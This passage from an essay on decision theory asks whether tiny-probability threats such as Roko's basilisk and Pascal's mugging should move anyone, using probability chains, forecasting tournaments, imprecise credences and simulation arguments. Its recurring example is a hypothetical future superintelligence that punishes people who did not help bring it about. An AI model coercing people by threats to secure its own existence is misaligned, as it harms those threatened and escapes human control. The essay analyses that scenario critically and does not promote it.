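An insurer starts by counting how often an event occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Without such cases, you can use a class of less similar ones, but then your choice of class largely determines the answer. You will start from a much higher frequency if you count Roko's AI among new technologies that critics called dangerous than if you count it among prophecies of punishment for unbelievers.

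A track record can expose estimates that are far too high, but it can't separate one tiny estimate from another, which also makes these credences hard to set. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that if you ask people about a set of one-in-a-billion events, probably none will happen, and you won't learn who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a chance of one in a million, another says one in a billion, and none occurs. The first gave that result a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.999999, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.001, which is almost no evidence for the second over the first. A third forecaster who said 1% each time gave the result a chance of only about 1 in 23,000, so we can dismiss those estimates.

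### Long chains of conditions

The four conditions in the earlier table can be split further, as below. The values are again invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Its goals make it want to have had more help | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| It sees a point in punishing past conduct | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
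| It can find out what you knew and did | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| It can harm you or someone you care about | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| It punishes this omission and not some other | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **All six** | **about 4 in a billion** | **3 in a million** | **1.2 in a thousand** |

The probability of each condition varies by at most a factor of 20 between the low and high values, but the product varies by a factor of 320,000. If escaping the harm is worth $1 billion to you and paying removes the risk, refusing has an expected cost of about $4 on the low values, $3,000 on the middle ones and $1.2 million on the high ones. Careful people could therefore disagree sharply about whether to pay a demand for $1,000.

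A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to estimate the probability that a year of his own work would prevent a catastrophe. He multiplies five parameters, each uncertain by an order of magnitude, and calls the result horrendous. At worst, the errors compound to a factor of 100,000. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the uncertainty in orders of magnitude grows only with the square root of the number of parameters, giving a factor of about 170. But they may well not be independent, because someone who finds the whole story silly will probably lower every estimate.

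Splitting a claim into steps can also bias the answer. A determined critic can usually divide a claim into ten steps, and ten probabilities of 0.7 multiply to less than 3%. The result will be too low if she forgets to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, or if she leaves out other routes to the same harm. Storytelling biases the answer upward, because people often find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

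### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

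where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The last term is one in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the report's figure. The product P(X | not A) × P(not A) is a floor, and no refinement of the original calculation can take P(X) below it.

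One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can lie in the calculation, in the model of the particular case, or in the underlying theory. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

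The main test case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the collider at Brookhaven put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the risk the argument was meant to bound. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so correcting a flaw does not always raise the estimated risk.

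*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A bound that small is almost useless for estimating the overall risk unless the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is comparably small.

The same problem affects the leverage penalty, which gives the stranger's claim a prior of about 1/3^^^^3. Suppose the argument for this penalty has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the claim gets its complexity prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Your credence then cannot fall below about 10⁻³⁰³, which is far too high to offset 3^^^^3 lives. A penalty like this can offset the stakes only if you are almost perfectly certain of the theory behind it.

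Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but they argue that it raises an estimate already close to zero, because nearly any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, uncertainty lowers an estimate close to one. Somebody who is convinced by Roko's argument should therefore be less confident in it, because it too has many steps and has received little scrutiny.

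Others have worried that the method forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Similarly, when the compliance inequality is applied to a threat, the chance of error sets a minimum for both p_r, the probability of harm if you refuse, and p_c, the probability of harm if you comply. If allowing for error raises both by the same amount, it gives you no new reason to comply.

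Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the revised estimate is still about one in ten million. The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Several independent reasons for dismissing a threat are more useful than one very precise probability. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three layers of argument: black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their charge; and if they could, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

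P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, remains hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues say that we have very little idea what it is for the collider. We have even less idea what it is for a stranger with magic powers.

### How people estimate tiny probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute tested judgements of this kind in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They first made forecasts in private and then debated them in teams, with cash prizes for good explanations. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6%, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the final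 medians were 3% and 0.38%.

Debate narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters only a little. Their median estimates for AI were 6% and 0.5% at the start. Karger warns that news during the tournament may explain some of the change. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. Individual estimates differed far more than the medians. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest.

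The wording of the question had the largest effect. In a separate survey, 912 college graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then asked the same group to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, both lower by a factor of more than half a million.

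The new question changed both the answer format and the examples, so we can't tell from the experiment which change caused the drop. When the researchers removed the rarest examples in a further survey, several people chose the lowest number on the list. Karger told 80,000 Hours that these people may be badly calibrated, or may be using the lowest number to mean "very unlikely". People also use large numbers loosely. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at perhaps 15%.

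The "1 in X" format can also mislead readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that they may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It recommends stating risks below 1% as frequencies, but with the same denominator throughout.

Nobody had yet tested the new wording on the experts or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview. An employee of the Institute, commenting on its announcement, expected it to affect them less because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. A critic in the same discussion was unconvinced, because a gap of six orders of magnitude could shrink a great deal and still matter.

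Examples may also improve estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the chance of dying from lightning, she moved to 1 in 70,000, and he put the true answer at around 1 in 50,000. He added that nobody knew whether giving examples helps on average. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment on questions with known answers, and the first few hundred responses suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts.

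*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares two other ways of asking, using five surveys of 1,147 people. In one, forecasters give the probability that a quantity will fall in a certain range. In the other, they are given a probability, such as 5%, and name the value that the quantity has that chance of falling below. The second format was more reliable for identifying skilled forecasters, but it doesn't help with a threat because "a future AI will punish me" is either true or false and has no range of values.

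Track records haven't settled whether to trust experts or superforecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. Both also did much better than educated members of the public, which supports listening to them about the next few years but doesn't resolve their eightfold disagreement about the probability of extinction by AI.

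### Ranges instead of single numbers

If the evidence does not favour 4 in a billion over 1 in a thousand, you might decline to choose and instead adopt an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities that you regard as all compatible with your evidence. You update on new evidence by applying Bayes' rule to each probability in the set. A likelihood ratio of 10 makes every tiny probability about ten times larger, so the ratio between the highest and the lowest stays about the same.

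A set of probabilities gives each act a set of expected utilities, so you need a new rule for choosing. In the earlier example of a $1,000 demand and a $1 billion harm, refusing has an expected cost of anywhere from $4 to $1.2 million across the table's full range of probabilities. The most permissive common rule, maximality, forbids an act only if some alternative is better under every probability in the set. Here it allows either choice, because paying is better at the top of the range and refusing is better at the bottom.

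Under a stricter rule, maximin expected utility, you choose the act whose worst expected utility is best. The worst expected cost is $1,000 if you pay and $1.2 million if you refuse, so you pay. This makes you vulnerable to anyone who can persuade you to include one alarmingly high probability in your range. But if paying might also lead to the harm, with the same upper limit on the probability, you refuse, because the worst expected cost of paying is then $1.2 million plus $1,000.

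The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that rational credences are single numbers. He imagines two bets on some claim H, offered one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees $5. If your credence in H is p, A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and B is worth 25p − 10. A is worth taking whenever p is below 0.6, and B whenever p is above 0.4, so anyone with a single credence who cares only about the money will take at least one. But if your credence is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has an expected loss at some credences in the range. Maximality then lets you decline both and pass up a certain $5.

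Threats create the same problem. Protection from the AI is worth between $4 and $1,200,000 to you, so maximality allows you to buy it for $1,000 today and to sell it back for $10 tomorrow. Each trade is permissible on its own, but together they lose you $990 for certain.

One reply is to judge plans rather than single choices. Declining both bets is $5 worse than taking both, whatever the probability of H, so maximality rules out that plan. Elga objects that once you have declined A, you face the same choice about B as someone who was never offered A, and it is odd that your past refusal should oblige you to accept. Defenders of plans can answer that being rational over time includes keeping to a plan. James Joyce has developed another defence, which separates belief from choice. If the evidence doesn't support a single number, you claim knowledge you don't have by adopting one, and problems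 with the rules for betting don't change that. However, a person facing a deadline must still pay or refuse, and she can't work out which to do from a range as wide as the one in the table.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

Using a range of probabilities still assumes that you know which possibilities you are assigning them to. Under *unawareness*, some possibilities have never occurred to you, and you grasp others only in outline. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this creates severe difficulties for anyone trying to do good over the very long run. You can group all the missing possibilities under "something else" and give that a probability, but you can't work out its expected utility without knowing what it contains.

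Suppose that, counting only the agents you have thought of, paying reduces the probability of harm by 4 in 10 billion. If the agents you haven't thought of could change that figure by as much as 100 in 10 billion in either direction, you don't know whether paying makes harm more or less likely. DiGiovanni thinks that imprecise credences are the right response in such cases, and that they often leave us with no reason to prefer one act over another.

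Not knowing which act the unknown effects favour is not evidence that they cancel out exactly, even if they seem as likely to favour one act as the other. Critics can point out that people make good decisions every day without knowing every possibility, but those decisions usually concern outcomes that people see and learn from, unlike the conduct of a superintelligence.

Even the certain loss of $1,000 may not settle whether to pay. If the unknown effects of paying could be worth anything from minus $10 million to plus $10 million, subtracting $1,000 still leaves a range that includes both gains and losses. You could decide using only the consequences you can assess. You would then keep your money, but only because you had left the threat out of the decision.

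### Small risks with evidence behind them

Low probability alone is no reason to ignore a danger. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely guard against risks of around one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators. Astronomers search for large asteroids, although the chance of one devastating the planet is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

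These estimates rest on flight records and observations of the sky, and more data would correct them if they were badly wrong. One commenter on the post argues that a one-in-a-trillion chance can be a sound basis for action if a well-tested model supports it. He distrusts probabilities that somebody has more or less made up and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The post's author shares much of this intuition but would include the doubt in the probability itself, lowering it more the further it is from solid evidence, and then use the result without further adjustment. This keeps ordinary expected utility, but somebody still has to decide how much to lower the probability.

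The boundary isn't sharp. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who had warned NASA also lacked large statistical trials. Decision-makers often have to use contested, imprecise expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper also argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to the debate about disaster from AI, because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. This is a fair reply about the general danger, and the tournament's medians support it. But those medians don't measure the chance that a particular AI will punish a particular person for failing to help it, which depends on a further chain of conditions.

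Another commenter suggests watching how quickly an estimate falls. Suppose somebody puts the probability of a threat at 1%. After a minute of argument it looks more like 0.1%, after another minute 0.01%, and the critic has five more arguments of similar quality but no time to give them. The believer can already expect those arguments to lower her estimate further. If she argues that the stakes are high enough for even a tiny probability to matter, she should multiply them by her best guess at where the estimate would settle, rather than by 0.01%.

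## Updating on the threat, and on its opposites

A target who has settled on even a rough prior has to revise it when a stranger makes the threat. The likelihood ratio is the probability that he would say these words if he had the powers he describes and would use them on anyone who refused, divided by the probability that he would say them otherwise.

### What the words are worth as evidence

Here is an invented example. You start with odds of 10⁻²⁰ that a given stranger is a genuine threatener. A genuine one would certainly announce it, while only one ordinary stranger in a million would ever try such a bluff. The likelihood ratio is 1/10⁻⁶, or 10⁶, so

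10⁻²⁰ × 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁴

The threat has made the claim a million times more probable, and it is still only a 1-in-100-trillion chance.

The ratio is high only because bluffers are rare. If one stranger in a thousand tried the same bluff, the ratio could not exceed 1,000, and the odds would rise only to 10⁻¹⁷. A threat therefore becomes weaker evidence as more people learn to imitate it, and anyone who demands five dollars today by threatening 3^^^^3 people has probably read about the case. The ratio also falls if genuine threateners rarely announce themselves. If only one in a hundred did, it would drop from 10⁶ to 10⁴.

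One reader of *Pascal's Mugging* argued that we can't judge this stranger by how honest people usually are, because either he is telling the truth and is not an ordinary person, or he has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit. Another reader replied that the stranger would still be a thinking being of some kind, so his words should match his deeds at least slightly more often than chance. When the stakes are this large, even a slight correlation is enough to leave the problem unsolved.

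### Credence and the size of the claim

Let N be the number of people the stranger threatens, and p(N) your credence, after hearing him, that refusing will kill them. The expected stake is N × p(N). The table shows four ways your credence might depend on N, each starting from the example's 10⁻¹⁴.

| Credence p(N) | Expected deaths, N = 10⁶ | N = 10²⁰ | N = 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ for every N | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁶ | 10²⁶ |
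| 10⁻¹⁴/√N | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁴/N | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁴/N² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁻⁵⁴ |

The stranger can make the expected stake as large as he likes by naming a bigger number in the first two rows, but not in the last two. The expected stake, N × p(N), stays at or below a limit S whatever number he names only if p(N) never exceeds S/N. Credence therefore has to fall at least as fast as 1/N.

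A liar can name any number with no effort, so a bigger number is no evidence of bigger powers. People often use this to explain the fall, but it cannot produce a fall of 1/N. Let g be the probability that someone with real power over N people would name that number, and b the probability that the stranger would name it if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is g/b, and since b cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot be lower than g. If genuine threateners always tell the truth, g is 1, so liars can at most bring the ratio down from 1,000,000 to 1. That returns you to your prior, while the stranger can still make the number larger by adding arrows.

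The ratio would keep falling only if g did, meaning that genuine threateners became ever less likely to state their true power as that power grew. A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that someone who can destroy a vast population with less effort than it takes to earn five dollars would do better to exaggerate tenfold and ask for six dollars, or ten. The reply was that a person who can really kill 3^^^3 people has no need to exaggerate. You might also doubt that such a being has any use for five dollars. That makes g small, but g would have to halve every time N doubled, and it is implausible that a being with power over two googol people is only half as likely to want the money as one with power over one googol.

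The first reader concluded that once a number is too large to check or even imagine, its size no longer matters. The threat is either overwhelming force, to which you must submit, or a bluff, which you should ignore. Acting on this rule stops the stranger from gaining anything by raising his number. But if your credence also ignores the size of N, he does gain by raising it, as in the first row of the table. His opponent pointed out that you could be certain of a lie to within 1/√(3^^^3) and still face an unimaginably large expected stake, as in the second row. If the likelihood ratio can't supply the missing factor of 1/N, the prior has to, as it does under the leverage penalty.

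### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, treated the stranger's number as a very unreliable measurement. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he starts with restaurant ratings. Most people would trust 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate applies the same preference to beers by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's own reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores about 4.88.

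Karnofsky does the same for the value of an act. He assumes that your prior for that value is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the error in the estimate is also normal. The standard deviation measures how widely each curve spreads, and about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre. Let m be the mean of the prior and s its standard deviation, x the estimate and e the standard deviation of its error. Dario Amodei worked out the adjusted mean at GiveWell's request:

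adjusted mean = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted toward the more precise one. Suppose m is 0 and s is 1, and somebody tells you an act is worth 10. If the error e is 0.1, the adjusted value is 9.9, so you can take the estimate almost literally. If e is 1, the adjusted value is 5, and if e is 10, it is about 0.1.

For the mugging, Karnofsky supposes that a claimed value of X is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, and sets e equal to X. The formula then reduces to X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X for large X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the stranger weakens his case by naming a larger number. Karnofsky finds this intuitive, since a threat to harm one person unless you pay $10 should count for more than a threat to harm 100. He contrasts it with the usual attempt at caution, which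 assumes the claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless and multiplies X by 0.0001, giving a product that still grows with X.

The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If e stayed at 10 while the claim rose to 1,000, the adjusted value would be 9.9 instead of 0.001. Assuming proportional error is reasonable when the claim comes from a stranger with no evidence, who could as easily have said any other number.

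The other assumption, about the tail of the prior, is much harder to defend. The tail is the part of a distribution far from its centre, and a normal distribution has an extremely thin one. The probability of a value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻²³, and the probability of one more than 40 above it is below 10⁻³⁴⁹. A complexity prior gives a 1,000-bit story a far higher probability than the 40-deviation figure, about 10⁻³⁰¹. Anyone who adopts a normal prior has therefore almost completely ruled out the mugger's story before hearing it.

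The result fails if we change the prior slightly, keeping Karnofsky's bell curve but reserving a probability of 10⁻³⁰¹ for the possibility that the claim is exactly right. Because the estimate is so rough, hearing it raises this probability by a factor of only about 1.6, so the reserved possibility adds about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰¹ × X to the act's expected value. This is negligible even compared with 1/X when X = 10¹⁰⁰, but it exceeds 10⁹⁹ when X = 10⁴⁰⁰, and expected value again favors doing what the stranger asks.

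Toby Ord made the objection in a comment at GiveWell. He agreed that estimates need adjusting towards a prior, but said that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is correct for the mugger. (A value is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve.) Karnofsky objected to the calculation in which Ord and his co-authors allowed a 90% chance that they were wrong, because it discounts a claim by a fixed factor, as the 99.99% method does. Ord and Karnofsky disagree about whether the prior should include tiny chances of enormous values, which can't be settled using the formula.

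Even for ordinary charities, the choice of prior makes a large difference. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it was among the best 5% for its kind. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Karnofsky doubts that people can usually put numbers on their priors, and he trusts his intuitions more than his formula.

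His adjustment does help with a related mistake. If you choose the highest of many rough estimates, it will tend to be too high, which is called the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Bayesian adjustments like Karnofsky's as a proposed cure. Someone who considers every threat she can imagine and worries about the one with the greatest expected harm has probably found the one she overestimates most. She should lower her estimate for that reason alone, even if she can't say by how much.

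### Agents that want the opposite

So far we have considered only agents that punish refusal. Some agents might instead punish compliance, which would raise p_c, the probability of harm if the target complies.

Critics of Pascal's original wager made this point long ago. Denis Diderot remarked that "[a]n Imam could reason just as well this way", and philosophers have developed his remark into the many-gods objection. If one god might save only Christians, another might save only Muslims, and a third might save only people who believe in no god. According to Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the idea of a god who favours sceptics goes back at least to Leslie Stephen in 1898, and David Hume had suggested earlier that a deity inclined to take offence at human folly might spare only the philosophical sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*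 mentions Martin's "perverse master", from 1983, who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

If rewards are infinite, any positive probability of a sceptic's god gives disbelief an infinite expected value, just like belief. Yudkowsky thought this easily disposed of Pascal's wager, because all the infinities are the same size and so arguably cancel. Duncan disagrees, and imagines an urn with 999,999 black marbles and one white one, and two lottery tickets for infinite happiness. One ticket wins if you draw a black marble, and the other wins only if you draw the white one. Both have infinite expected value, but nobody would be indifferent between them. A good theory must therefore let the probabilities matter, so Duncan replaces the infinite reward with an arbitrarily large finite one, H.

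If there is one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only sceptics, Christian belief then has the higher expected value only if

(probability of the Christians' god − probability of the sceptics' god) > f/H

where f is a finite number that collects the worldly gains and losses. This is the compliance inequality again, with heaven in place of the harm. Since H is as large as you like, f/H is practically zero, and only the difference between the two probabilities matters. Merely pointing out that a sceptics' god is possible does not defeat the wager. Duncan defends a more modest objection, that nobody is in a position to say that the Christians' god is the more probable of the two. Christians can reply that they have scripture on their side and the sceptics' god has none, so Duncan has to argue that the New Testament is weak testimony, written down decades later by people who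 were not eyewitnesses.

Opposite agents are an even less certain defence against a mugger. Suppose that, given the threat, the probability p_r that refusing is punished is 10⁻¹⁴, and that the probability p_c of meeting an agent who punishes compliance is smaller by one part in a million. The difference is 10⁻²⁰, so if 10³⁰ lives are at stake, paying still saves an expected 10 billion of them. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the two probabilities have to match to within a margin too small to write down. Any remaining difference could just as well favour refusing.

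Like scripture, the stranger's threat is testimony for one possibility over its opposite, though it may be very poor testimony. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that the stranger might be making threats just to test people. Suppose you thought beforehand that a tester who kills the victims if you *pay* was exactly as probable as an honest threatener, with odds of 10⁻²⁰ for each. Suppose also that an honest threatener would certainly make the threat, while a tester would make it one time in a hundred. With bluffers at one in a million, as before, hearing the threat raises the odds to 10⁻¹⁴ for the honest threatener and 10⁻¹⁶ for the tester. The possibility of a tester therefore reduces the case for paying by only 1%. To cancel that case, you would need a reason to think testers were a hundred times more common than honest threateners to begin with, or just as likely to make the threat.

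### Two kinds of cluelessness

When we infer a threat, nobody has told us of it, so it may seem safer to assume that the threat and its opposites cancel out. In *Cluelessness* (2016), a paper about the unforeseeable effects of our actions, Greaves explains when that assumption is justified.

Her first example is helping an old lady across the road. This changes when each of you reaches every later point on your journeys, and so whom you hold up. Before long it affects which children other people conceive, and one of those children's descendants could be a murderous dictator. The actual effects do not fade with time or cancel out. If your act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or worse, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and that distance grows as effects accumulate.

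But a decision depends on the effects you can expect, and Greaves finds that these do cancel. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is a precise and equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping her does. If you give the two stories in each pair equal credence, the unforeseeable effects add exactly zero to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. The reader's worry that typing QWERTYUIOP might set off a catastrophe in our simulators' world is an example of it.

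Her argument relies on a version of the Principle of Indifference, the rule that you should give equal credence to possibilities when your evidence favours none of them. Unrestricted, the rule contradicts itself. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you could give "the book is red" a probability of a half, because it is either red or not, or a tenth, because you can think of ten colours. The same problem arises with threats. If you list "the agent punishes refusal" and "the agent punishes compliance", each gets a half and they cancel. But if you split the second into "the agent punishes compliance out of contempt" and "the agent punishes compliance to spite a rival", and give all three equal credence, compliance is twice as likely to be punished as refusal.

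Greaves replies that the rule still holds in some cases, such as a coin you know nothing about, even if nobody can yet say exactly which cases those are. Critics of her distinction doubt that real cases are ever perfectly balanced. Even with two similar chairs, one is a step closer or slightly more likely to have splinters. Such differences don't matter for everyday stakes, but they do if you multiply them by 3^^^^3.

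In complex cluelessness, you have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving a child's life also affects the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so you have no grounds for giving them equal weight. Greaves tentatively suggests using imprecise credences in such cases.

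Roko's basilisk belongs in this second group. The AI might gain from being feared, which is a reason to expect punishment. On the other side, punishing a past choice would take resources, and there may be rivals who object to the help. These considerations have nothing in common that would make them balance. Someone who dismisses the basilisk because "it all cancels out" is claiming more precision than she has, and so is someone who claims to know that complying is safer.

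### Does fame break the tie?

In January 2026, a LessWrong user asked whether there was a single clear reason to dismiss threats of this kind, one more persuasive than the reasons for not paying Pascal's mugger. Another user, Interstice, answered that we don't know what future extorters would want. Two possible AIs might hate each other, so that helping one would bring punishment from the other.

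The questioner replied that these possibilities were not equally probable, because the best-known version of the basilisk was a focal point. A focal point, or Schelling point, is a choice that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Far more people have heard of an AI that punishes those who didn't help it than of any rival with the opposite demand. The questioner added that an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to, and compared this to chess, where you can't predict a powerful program's next move but can guess that it will give up a pawn rather than a queen.

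Interstice thought that an idea's prominence among "largely clueless humans" had very little to do with which AI would exist, and that nobody knew what a superintelligence would treat as a focal point. We also know the rules of chess and have centuries of experience with it, but neither is true of bargaining with superintelligences. And making one AI more likely to control the future makes others less likely to, so wanting to exist doesn't favour any particular one.

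The basilisk became famous because of a 2010 blog post and the reaction to it. It would be just as famous if no such AI were ever going to exist, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and its fame is almost no evidence that one will. Fame could still affect which demand an AI would enforce if it already meant to punish people. A threat can influence only people who can work out what the threatener wants, and a well-known demand is easier to work out. But an AI that wanted to discourage extortion could use the same fame to identify people who had given in. Fame may therefore raise both p_r and p_c, and nobody has shown which rises more.

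In a follow-up post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the questioner argued that the comparison with Pascal's mugging breaks down because the AI would belong to a much smaller set of possible worlds. It would arise on our planet, perhaps within decades, whereas the mugger's powers come from outside the known universe. The questioner also replied to Interstice that AIs able to compete for influence over their human creators should also be able to cooperate, and would gain more by doing so. Cooperation would remove the conflict between A and B, but the AIs might agree either to punish the unhelpful or to leave them alone and save the resources.

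The point about nearby worlds is sound, but it supports both sides of the argument. An AI within our universe is more probable than a wizard outside it and can do less harm, so the opposing possibilities no longer have to cancel almost exactly to justify refusing. When a demand costs $1,000 and you value escaping the harm at $2 trillion, as in the first table of conditions, refusing is the better choice unless complying lowers the probability of harm by more than 1 in 2 billion. In the January exchange, the questioner put this reduction at more than 1 in 1,000. Another user's best guess was 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100, a range that extends well below and well above the threshold.

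## Threats that work by simulating the target

In the threats discussed so far, the target knows who she is and doubts only whether the threatener is real. A threatener that can copy people can also make her doubt whether she is the original or a copy. If she is a copy, she is already under the threatener's control, and it can punish her without reaching across time or between universes.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

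Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) opens with Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force saying that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match his at every moment, so both are now reading the message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. If not, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages, and he does not care what happens to duplicates. Elga concludes that he should surrender anyway, because he can no longer be sure that he is Dr. Evil.

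The conclusion relies on a principle of indifference for self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who you are or what time it is. If two positions in the same possible world feel exactly alike, you should give them equal credence. With N duplicates there are N + 1 people in the same state, so your credence that you are a duplicate should be N/(N + 1). That is 1/2 for one duplicate, 0.9 for nine and 0.999999 for a million.

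Suppose Dr. Evil values his plan at 100 and escaping torture at 60. If he surrenders, he loses the plan only if he is the original, and if he refuses, he is tortured only if he is a duplicate. With one duplicate, his expected loss is 0.5 × 100 = 50 if he surrenders and 0.5 × 60 = 30 if he refuses, so he refuses. With two duplicates, the expected losses are about 33 and 40, so he surrenders. In general, he should surrender if the number of duplicates times the harm exceeds the value of the plan, so a threatener can make up for a mild punishment by making more duplicates.

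Elga is uneasy about this because Dr. Evil could use the same method in defence. He could fill his battlestation in advance with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. This would raise p_c, the probability of harm if he complies. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, so the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race".

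### The case for equal credence

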